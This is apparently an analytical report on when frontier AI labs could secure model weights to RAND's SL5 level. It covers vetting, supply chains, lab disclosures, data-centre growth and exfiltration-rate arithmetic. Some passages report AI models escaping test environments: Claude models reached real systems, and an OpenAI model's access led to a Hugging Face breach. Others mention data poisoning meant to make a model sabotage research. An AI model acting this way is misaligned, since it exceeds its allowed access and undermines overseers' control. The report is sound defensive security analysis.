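The standard divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, at least one of them a top-level custodian. Keeping a single pair on duty around the clock takes at least nine full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. A lab with several sites would need many more, especially since top-level staff must also escort visitors and repair workers.

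A lab can begin vetting staff long before its buildings are ready. It needs a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's form, interviews with the most sensitive candidates and their references, and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. It must also find out how much monitoring the law allows, which Thiergart and colleagues single out as difficult in California and Illinois. They have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

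Private vetting may not be good enough against a state that can recruit or plant an employee. A company can use only the sources legally open to it, so better checks may require a classified government contract, shared intelligence or a new law. Nevo cites the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent for such a law, but nobody can reliably predict when one would pass. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart dismissed ordinary government clearances as too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

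Delays in vetting can also hold up the other work, because the people who build the site and install the equipment have to be vetted before they start. Vetting them later cannot undo what a dishonest employee has already copied or tampered with.

### Suppliers

Supply-chain control has to begin before a lab orders equipment. The lab needs contracts that extend its security requirements to its suppliers' own suppliers, and the skills to inspect deliveries using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. Inspectors can work while construction continues, but a hidden change made in a chip factory could bypass every later defence. If the lab discovers the change after installation, it has to replace the hardware.

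For supply chains, Thiergart and colleagues set a more lenient standard than RAND's original description of SL5, which called for hardware and software developed internally or by an extremely reliable source. They ask for several suppliers where feasible, and for other protections where the market offers too little choice. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart explained that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The compromise makes a date of 2028 or 2029 more realistic, but it gives more opportunity to a state that can tamper with foreign factories.

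The standard also covers the risk that an attacker could poison training data, for example to make a model sabotage research or help with a theft. New data must be held in a separate area until it passes screening. A lab can build the holding area on schedule, but reliably detecting hidden attacks is an unsolved research problem. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that solving it requires breakthroughs that may not come.

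### Durations of comparable projects

No one has built an SL5 AI data centre, so the best check on these plans is to compare them with projects that resemble parts of one. An encouraging example is the classified cloud service that Amazon built for the intelligence agencies. The CIA chose Amazon in 2013, and the service was running in 2014 despite a legal challenge from IBM. But Amazon was adapting an existing product for a customer that already had secure sites and cleared staff. An AI lab has to create much of this from scratch.

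The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is a closer match. Work began in January 2011 and was due to finish in 2013, but electrical failures delayed completion until 2014. The project took more than three years even though the agency had long experience of secure buildings and the site needed only about 65 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites use. At that pace, a lab would need to break ground in about September 2026 to open a new site by the end of 2029. AI companies now build ordinary data centres much faster, so a determined lab might beat this schedule, but it would still need the shielding and inspections that distinguish a high-security site from an ordinary one.

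The US embassy in Moscow is a strong argument for vetting builders and suppliers before work starts. Construction began in 1979, partly with concrete sections that Soviet workers had made off-site. The Americans found listening devices throughout the structure and stopped work in 1985. They later rebuilt the top of the building with their own workers and materials, and the embassy opened in 2000. Political arguments caused much of the delay, though, and a lab in the United States would control its site far better.

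Ordinary equipment can also delay a project. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* puts the wait for electrical transformers at one to two years. A lab can order them while it designs the building, but only if it knows roughly how much power the site will use.

These projects make 2028 look very early for a large new SL5 site. A small site for a single internal model could plausibly open in 2029 if the lab has already started and accepts chips that don't meet the standard. Protecting all of a lab's training and research would probably take longer.

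### How much the planners' dates can bear

RAND's example of five years and the task force's target both give a date of about 2029, but they are not independent. The task force's standard adopts RAND's definition of SL5, and some of the same people contributed to both, including the security executives Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables. Their experience makes the lists of obstacles valuable but gives less support to the dates, since no public schedule shows how the parts would fit together.

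Many of the planners want the project to happen. The Foresight Institute's profile of Thiergart lists gaining time for AI safety research among the task force's aims. Advocates have reason to stress how long a project will take, so that others start now, and to present it as achievable, so that others think it worth starting. These incentives may bias the estimated date in opposite directions. Lab employees who helped with the standard know the practical constraints, but their companies would have to pay to meet strict requirements.

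A lack of government help or suitable chips would delay the date, while simpler designs, or using AI for some of the work, could bring it forward. The task force's trials should soon provide better evidence than expert opinion. According to MATS, a research training programme, its team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI labs. The prototypes could show how long code approval takes, how much research slows down, and which controls fail under attack, but they will reveal less about the time needed for new chips or laws.

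## What the labs disclose and what outside reviewers find

We can use an engineering schedule to estimate when a lab will be secure only if we know its current level of security and whether it is doing the work. Outside reviews and the labs' own publications indicate that OpenAI and Anthropic are about two levels short of SL5. No leading lab appears to have publicly committed to reaching a particular RAND level by a particular date.

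### The December 2026 security reviews

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the story, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. A lab at SL3 should keep out crime syndicates and dishonest employees, but a lab just below it may fail to stop some of them.

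Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined security at the two companies, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3. According to Faisal, she called this well below what is needed against a highly capable state such as China, and said she and others had been warning about it for years. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. Neuberger thinks the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also thinks their spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI.

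*Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. This adds only a little support for that estimate, because outside observers may all rely on the same public information.

Anthropic disputes how the reviews have been described and says RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders can't see much of what separates SL2 from SL3, such as whether two people really have to approve each sensitive operation. A reviewer without access could rate a lab too low by overlooking good controls, or too high by assuming that a control on paper works in practice.

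The objection matters much less for the security date, which depends on SL5. Anthropic does not claim to be near that level, and its documents exclude the most capable attackers from the threats it aims to stop.

### What Anthropic's security is meant to stop

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own ASL-3 standard, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) gives the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company says it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

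According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic concedes that its security is not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and says that no frontier developer meets that bar. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so by this account Anthropic had spent more than a year holding models it could not adequately protect.

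The exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits the reported rating, because a lab that stops most criminals but not its best-placed employees would be rated just below SL3.

The number of people excluded depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider, which Anthropic has defined as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process the weights. Some critics read this as including staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, if they can reach the machines physically or over a network, which would leave a large group of people outside the standard. Defenders reply that hardly any of those staff have authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic does protect against the rest.

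The Risk Report also describes gaps in monitoring. Offline monitoring, which checks activity after it happens, did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. Insiders are the attackers most likely to know where such gaps are.

Some of the models at stake are not available to the public. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an internal Anthropic model called Model 2. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model outside the company at the time. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. On a broader index of ability, it was only about a month ahead. Model 2 therefore fits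 Banerjee's description of a model especially worth stealing.

### What self-reports and reviews can establish

Anthropic's statement about state attackers roughly agrees with the leaked rating but is more persuasive, because it admits a weakness and a company gains little by exaggerating its own failings. For that reason, such an admission is also better evidence than a company's assurance that its security is strong.

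However, a lab can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Zvi notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. In April 2026 the company needed an outside tip to learn that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission, though according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* nobody took any weights. Neither episode involved a skilled spy trying to stay hidden, who would be harder to notice.

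Labs also have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic leaves details that might help an attacker out of its public roadmap, and shows the full version to its employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a protection missing from the public version is secret or doesn't exist. The published information also goes out of date quickly. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, so its contents were nearly five months old by the time of the December reviews.

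A reviewer with inside access can overcome some of these problems. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, unpublished material for a review of part of Anthropic's February report. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That section was not about theft, but the case shows that a reviewer with access can still disagree with the company in public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

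Reading documents is still a weak test of security. Hiring people to break in is a better one, because a successful attempt proves that there is a hole. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how Hacktron, a small security firm, got into OpenAI with far fewer resources than a state has.

Failed attempts to reach the weights prove much less than successful ones. If the true chance of success were 26 percent per attempt, a team would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a success rate above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 149 consecutive failures. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers, and no company can hire a team that resembles an OC5 operation. Reviews can therefore show that a lab has not reached SL5 far more easily than they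 can show that it has.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic is unusually open about its plans. It keeps old versions of its goals in *Previous goals* (2026), and readers can use the dates to check whether the work is on time.

| Security goal | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April |
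| First phase of an isolated research environment | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | Anthropic reported in October that it had broadly achieved this |
| Prototype for proving which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic reported success in October |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still to come |
| Major hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | In progress; Anthropic added two areas in October |

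The isolated environment is the closest to what SL5 requires. The first version of the goal, from February 2026, listed it among seven candidate projects. The others included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, a trial of continuous staff vetting, and a trial in which even Anthropic's researchers would access models only through software interfaces. All of these correspond to measures in RAND's higher levels. Anthropic chose the isolated environment and the project to prove which weights produced an output. The latter guards mainly against secret changes to a model, so it does little to prevent theft.

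On 2 April Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase, which was to list the components needed and give an early estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the people and money into general hardening first. It also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". SL5 depends on such isolation, so if that doubt is justified, Anthropic could not reach SL5 until some point between May 2027 and May 2028, and it would still have to meet SL5's other requirements.

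Anthropic's October update was more encouraging. The company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in it to see how much productivity it would lose. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to change and started using some of the controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The prototype went beyond the list and estimates that the first phase called for. But Anthropic did not give much attention to physical security, which had been part of the project from the start and which the SL5 Standard treats as one of the slowest parts. The public update also does not give a figure for the lost productivity or a date for full isolation, and Anthropic does not withdraw its doubt from May. Researchers constantly change their code, so doing research in isolation is harder than running a finished model there.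 The planned deployment would therefore not settle whether a whole lab can work in isolation.

The July 2027 goal is harder to interpret because it is defined by the number of improvements completed, not by which attackers Anthropic could then stop. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas of security. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to the list, because it is now building more of its own sites. Anthropic says in the roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, so if the few missing items included the easiest way in, it could meet the goal and gain little protection against a state.

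Anthropic has mostly kept to its roadmap, with one delay of four and a half months, but completing the roadmap would not bring it to SL5. If the company meets every goal on time, by July 2027 it will have stronger general defences, better monitoring and some experience of isolation.

Anthropic's own forecast makes the timing look worse. The company thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening goal is not among those it names. If such a model arrived between January and March, Anthropic would hold it for three to six months before the hardening was due to finish.

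A later model would narrow the gap. According to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Anthropic has put off its next large training run until at least January 2027. If the run takes several months, the model might arrive around the same time as the security hardening.

### OpenAI's pauses and containment

OpenAI's main public security changes of 2026 came after its own models got out of their test environments. In August the company slowed its most advanced training after failures in its systems led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI began reviewing each workload before letting it resume. It strengthened the barriers around jobs that run model-written code and began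 separating riskier jobs from the internet. It also removed shared services that an intruder might exploit and cut back on standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs keep even when they don't need them.

These changes did not solve the problem at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

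Many of these measures also help protect against theft. A barrier that stops a model from reaching the internet also removes a route for an intruder to send out its weights, and limiting standing privileges reduces what an intruder can reach with a stolen staff account. But a training network without internet access may still connect to offices, suppliers or other company systems, so it is not necessarily air-gapped. RAND's SL5 rules out all such connections.

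The halt system is less useful against theft than the figure of 35 seconds suggests, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and a careful thief may go unnoticed for weeks. If someone raised the alarm immediately, a quick halt would limit the loss. In 35 seconds, a connection carrying a billion bits per second could move about 4.4 gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of a two-terabyte model, and a connection a hundred times faster could move about a fifth of it. A system built to stop a model's output may also do nothing about an administrator who copies the files directly.

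The pauses show that a leading lab will give up some training time for security when it has just seen a failure. SL5 would require more, because a lab would have to accept permanent sacrifices before anything has visibly gone wrong.

### Which labs commit to a level

Anthropic's policy names a RAND security level but does not commit the company to reaching it. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent any attacker, even one backed by a top-tier state, from becoming much more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic promises to carry out ambitious security projects and monitor its AI development closely, but says it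 cannot follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

SL4 may also be too low for the stated purpose. It is not meant to stop top-priority state operations, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for one. Labs could remain exposed even if the whole industry adopted the recommendation in full.

Google DeepMind recommends security levels based on what a model can do. According to AI Lab Watch, which is critical of the companies' plans, these range from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for models that leave humans with almost no role in AI research and SL3 for slightly less capable models. AI Lab Watch says the plans lack the details that would make them credible and any means of holding the company to them, and notes that Google DeepMind repeatedly calls the levels recommendations.

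Tying a security level to a capability threshold creates a timing problem, because SL4 probably takes more than a year to build, while a new model can cross the threshold as soon as its training ends. A company that waited until then would have to stop using the model for a year or more, or use it without the recommended protection. To avoid this, it has to start building long before it knows when the model will arrive, so it could publish a date for reaching SL4.

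OpenAI's main regulatory document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company manages severe risks under Californian and European law. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not require any particular level of security.

The public knows much less about the other developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese companies. Information security is one of the measures such policies cover. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. These grades are for safety in general, and a company can neglect safety research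 but still protect its model weights well, or the reverse.

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so a thief would gain only by stealing an unreleased one. The lack of information matters more for closed models, because a state that wants a frontier model can choose the least protected lab that has one, and nobody outside the labs can say which lab that is.

Labs have also brought in people with intelligence experience. OpenAI, for example, appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024. Someone with his background knows how states attack and what good defences look like. But former officials cannot pass on current secrets, which is partly why Rosen wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

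### Why labs may spend too little

According to Rosen, the main measures the labs still need are isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. All of these would slow the development of new models. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a careful developer paused for safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

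Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that it makes no sense for American labs to push the frontier forward until they are secure against states. The labs often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but if China can steal an automated researcher, they lose that lead just when it matters most.

Which argument is stronger depends on how much the security delays research. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. With the invented rates used earlier, partial measures that halve the rate of theft cut the chance of a theft over two years from 45 to 26 percent. Without the measures, the expected lead is 55 percent of eight months, or 4.4 months. If they delay research by two months, it is 74 percent of six months, also 4.4 months. The measures are therefore worth taking if the delay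 is less than about two months, equivalent to slowing research by about 8 percent over the two years. This makes the productivity loss Anthropic has been measuring in its prototype very important, and it would help if the company published the figure.

The calculation treats the country as a single competitor, but its labs also compete with each other. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind an American rival whose weights are just as easy to steal, and the country gets little extra protection in return. Each company may therefore have good reason to wait, even if all of them would be better off moving together. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, saying it will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

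Even a lab with no competitors would probably spend too little on security because, as IFP pointed out, it would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cause $100 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear $10 billion. Measures that cut the chance of theft by 19 percentage points would be worth $19 billion to society but only $1.9 billion to the lab, so the lab would turn them down if they cost $5 billion.

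A legal requirement of the kind Neuberger wants would address both problems, because it would bind competitors equally and apply regardless of how much a theft would hurt the lab. It would work only if inspectors had access inside the labs, which RAND's reviewers reportedly lacked. It would also need to apply well before a dangerous model exists, because the strongest protections take years to prepare.

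## How the growth of computing sites enlarges the target

A lab has to protect every site that holds its weights, and the number of those sites is rising quickly. Most of them belong to other companies. If a lab plans its security around the sites it uses today, the plan may cover only part of its computing by the time the security work is finished.

### How fast the sites are growing

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw about 1.2 GW. In mid-November, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch's data, listed 76 sites in operation and 20 under construction.

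Some of the rise in Epoch's totals comes from wider coverage, so growth is better measured over a fixed set of sites. In the version of the data republished by Globaia (2026), the same sites grew from 5.3 GW in September 2025 to 13.3 GW a year later. If builders keep to their plans, these sites will reach about 35 GW by the end of 2028, around the time the SL5 Task Force hopes to have its option ready. The past growth rate probably overstates growth across the industry, because Epoch concentrates on data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Its figures for single sites are also rough, with about 80 percent falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

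Anthropic is growing even faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year.

Epoch AI's list from June 2026 names the owners and users of many sites:

| Lab | Owner of the site | Sites | Running in June 2026 |
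|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | 1 | 1 |

The true numbers are higher. For example, Epoch AI does not link any Google site to Anthropic, although Anthropic uses Google's chips. Anthropic has also signed several deals since June. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of them, a six-year, $45 billion lease in West Virginia from the London firm Nscale.

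### What a new site adds

A new site creates risks before it holds any weights. Builders, electricians and equipment installers need access to the whole building, and one of them could hide a listening device or tamper with a cable, as happened at the US embassy in Moscow. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That leaves little time to vet a large and changing workforce.

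Every server has firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls its parts. Most servers also contain a small second computer that lets administrators restart or update them remotely, usually over a separate management network. An attacker who controls these layers may be able to bypass the protections in the software above them.

Different chips need different firmware, drivers and repair tools. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its models on four chip families, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Using four protects the company from a shortage of any one, but its security staff must inspect and patch four sets of low-level software, and a thief needs to get through only one. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that labs aiming for SL5 should radically simplify their systems, because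 complexity gives attackers more openings.

The people who run a site often work for several companies. In Dalton, Georgia, Core Scientific rebuilt a data centre to house chips belonging to CoreWeave, a cloud company. Epoch lists OpenAI as a possible user, with low confidence. If that is right, OpenAI relies on two other companies for access to the machines. Anthropic shares its Fluidstack site with G42, and it rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. A landlord's technician has no password for the weights but may be able to replace a drive or connect a device to a server. Encryption limits what the technician can learn if it also covers the weights while they are in use.

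Outside operators can improve security too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have protected large data centres for much longer than any AI lab has, and a lab that moved out of their buildings would lose some of that experience. Anthropic is taking on more of the work itself. In October 2026 it added physical and platform security to its goals, citing its data-centre construction and its growing use of "bare-metal" machines. Customers rent these machines whole, without the cloud provider's usual layer of software. Bare-metal rental reduces outsiders' access through that layer, but the customer has to secure more of the machine. Anthropic aims to finish most of the physical and platform security work by July 2027, and on Parekh's figures its capacity will nearly double between 2026 and 2027.

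Once the site opens, the lab copies the weights to it. A site that serves many users holds many copies, because each group of chips that answers questions needs its own. Epoch estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of 818,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If half of it served one model and each copy took up the equivalent of 100 H100s (both figures are invented), the site would hold about 4,000 copies. Repair staff would then have far more machines to open, move and throw away. A thief would not get 4,000 independent chances, though, because the copies would share the same guards and software.

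A site abroad is also subject to another country's laws. G42's site in the United Arab Emirates is the largest example. In June, Epoch expected it to have the computing power of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and two million by early 2028, more than any site has today. The host government could compel local employees to cooperate, inspect the building or take it over. These risks are smaller in a close ally such as Norway, where Anthropic has a six-year deal for 133 megawatts, according to Forkast News. Even there, the lab depends on another country's courts, police and vetting rules.

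A lab can avoid some of this danger by keeping its strongest unreleased models at a few sites in its home country. But customers want the best public models, and a lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to run those models wherever it can.

The effect of adding sites on the yearly rate of theft, h, depends on how many weaknesses the sites share. A flaw in the lab's own software may expose every site at once, so adding a site hardly changes the risk from such flaws. Dishonest guards and tampered equipment are mostly local, so the risk from them grows with each site. As an invented example, suppose the shared weaknesses contribute 0.1 to h and each site adds 0.02. A lab with six sites has a rate of 0.22 and a 36 percent chance of at least one theft over two years. With twelve sites, the rate is 0.34 and the chance is 49 percent. If the lab halved the risk each site adds while doubling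 the number of sites from six to twelve, the rate would stay at 0.22.

### How long a limit on outgoing traffic holds up a thief

If a lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs about 18.5 days to send out two terabytes. The lab therefore has more than two weeks to notice the theft and cut the connection.

More generally, the time in seconds is

T = 8S/(nfC),

where S is the size of the model in bytes, C is the limit at each site in bits per second, n is the number of sites the thief copies from, and f is the share of the limit that the thief can use without attracting attention.

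| Sites | Limit per site | Share the thief uses | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 megabits | All | 18.5 days |
| 1 | 10 megabits | 10% | 185 days |
| 1 | 100 megabits | 10% | 18.5 days |
| 6 | 100 megabits | 10% | 3.1 days |
| 6 | 100 megabits | All | 7.4 hours |

A careful thief who hides in the normal traffic of one small site would need half a year to copy a model's weights. As the lab grows, the same thief could finish in about three days. Copying from six sites means breaking into all six, which is much harder unless they share a flaw. But if each site has its own monitoring team, each team would see only a small leak, and the lab would have to add up the traffic from all its sites to notice that a whole model was being stolen.

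The limit on outbound data tends to rise because legitimate output grows. At the rates used earlier, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 6,000 AI agents. A lab that wanted 60,000 agents at the site would have to raise the limit tenfold or send out less of what the agents write.

A site that serves the public needs a high limit on outgoing traffic. If it sent a million customers 50 tokens a second each, the text alone would take 1.6 billion bits per second. At that rate, two terabytes of model weights could leave in under three hours, so a traffic limit offers little protection by itself. According to the SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.), such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise the lab needs other controls.

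Larger models help the defender because there is more to copy and because the same chips write fewer tokens, so the limit on outgoing data can be lower. If a site uses all its computing power to write text, the time needed to copy the model out is roughly proportional to the square of the model's size divided by the site's computing power. Epoch finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At a site growing that fast, the model would have to become about 1.8 times larger each year to keep the copying time constant. If software became more efficient, the model would have to grow even faster, because the same chips would produce more text.

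### Training across several sites

The limit on outgoing traffic also hinders training one model at several sites. Each site calculates how the weights should change and shares the result, called a gradient. A gradient contains about one number for every weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. In ordinary training, the machines combine their gradients after every step. If a step took ten seconds, sharing a two-terabyte gradient each time would require 1.6 trillion bits per second, or 160,000 times the 10-megabit limit. A connection that fast could also transfer the whole model out in ten seconds.

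This is why the SL5 Standard, which confines each weight enclave to one facility, also forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The rule could greatly reduce the computing power a lab can use to train a model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s and that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which OpenAI also uses, has that of 0.77 million. A lab that could train on all of both sites would have 75 percent more computing power than one confined to Abilene.

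A lab could get round the rule by sending the gradients by courier. The standard allows large transfers on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange gradients this way once a day during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, so each site can do a lot of work by itself. Sending two terabytes a day is equivalent to a steady connection of about 185 megabits per second. But the sites' versions of the model diverge between deliveries, which may waste some of the training. The lab also has to protect the drives in transit and store their encryption keys separately.

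Encrypted long-distance links would be far more convenient, and Thiergart and colleagues say that new evidence about their security may change the requirements.

A lab could also avoid the problem by training at one very large site. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, over 80 percent more than the largest site today. An enclave might cover several buildings on such a campus, with protected cables between them, but the standard does not yet specify how large an enclave can be. Training at one site would be simpler to secure, but the lab could fall behind competitors that combined several.

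### Whether new sites can be secure from the start

Growth also gives labs a chance to replace poorly secured buildings with better ones. According to Globaia's figures, more than 60 percent of the capacity planned for the end of 2028 had yet to open in September 2026. Shielding, guarded entrances and separate management networks are much cheaper to build into a new site than to add to a working one. A campus with twice the power also does not need twice as many gates or guards. If most growth comes from bigger campuses, the number of places to defend will rise more slowly than computing capacity.

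Labs have some power to demand these features. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a venture with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build sites where Anthropic will be the main tenant. Macquarie (2026) describes each as "purpose-built" for Anthropic's growing capacity needs. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the 15 GW Anthropic has contracted is for specific sites, so Anthropic may still be able to influence the design of the rest. Governments could encourage this, for instance by adopting Thiergart's proposal to offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a high security level.

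It is unclear whether any lab is using this opportunity to build an SL4 or SL5 site. Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres for Anthropic, at least knows what SL5 would require, because its security chief contributed to the draft standard. But Anthropic did not focus on physical security in its prototype of an isolated research environment.

The main obstacle to more secure sites is the pressure to open them quickly. Parekh estimates that opening capacity a month early is worth $1.3 billion, so a three-month delay for a more secure design would cost about $4 billion, before any spending on shielding or guards. Time is also running out to change the designs. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that will start between 2026 and 2028, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic usually commits to the building first and chooses the chips later,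 so it could install safer chips if they arrive in time. The walls are much harder to change, and some of the power and facility contracts run for 20 years.

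## Whether AI can shorten the security build-out

Labs could secure their weights sooner by giving some of the work to their own models. AI can already find software flaws, rewrite code and read logs much faster than people can. It helps far less with constructing buildings, making chips or vetting staff. How much time AI saves therefore depends on which tasks are holding up the build-out.

IFP divides the route to SL5 into five kinds of work, and AI could plausibly help with parts of each.

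| Kind of work | What AI can speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding and fixing flaws, rewriting code, proving it correct | Approval, testing and installation |
| Hardware | Checking designs and built-in software | Chip fabrication and delivery |
| Staff | Searching records for suspicious activity | Interviews, background checks, new laws |
| Buildings | Drafting and checking plans | Construction and inspection |
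| Operations | Reviewing settings, reading logs, running test attacks | Changing how researchers work |

### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could search their own code for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

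Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, including many that its own systems rely on. By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent deserved the rating.

Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public count of open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures below come from a copy that Openwall (2026), a security site, published at the time, and the November figures come from Anthropic's current count (2026).

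| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

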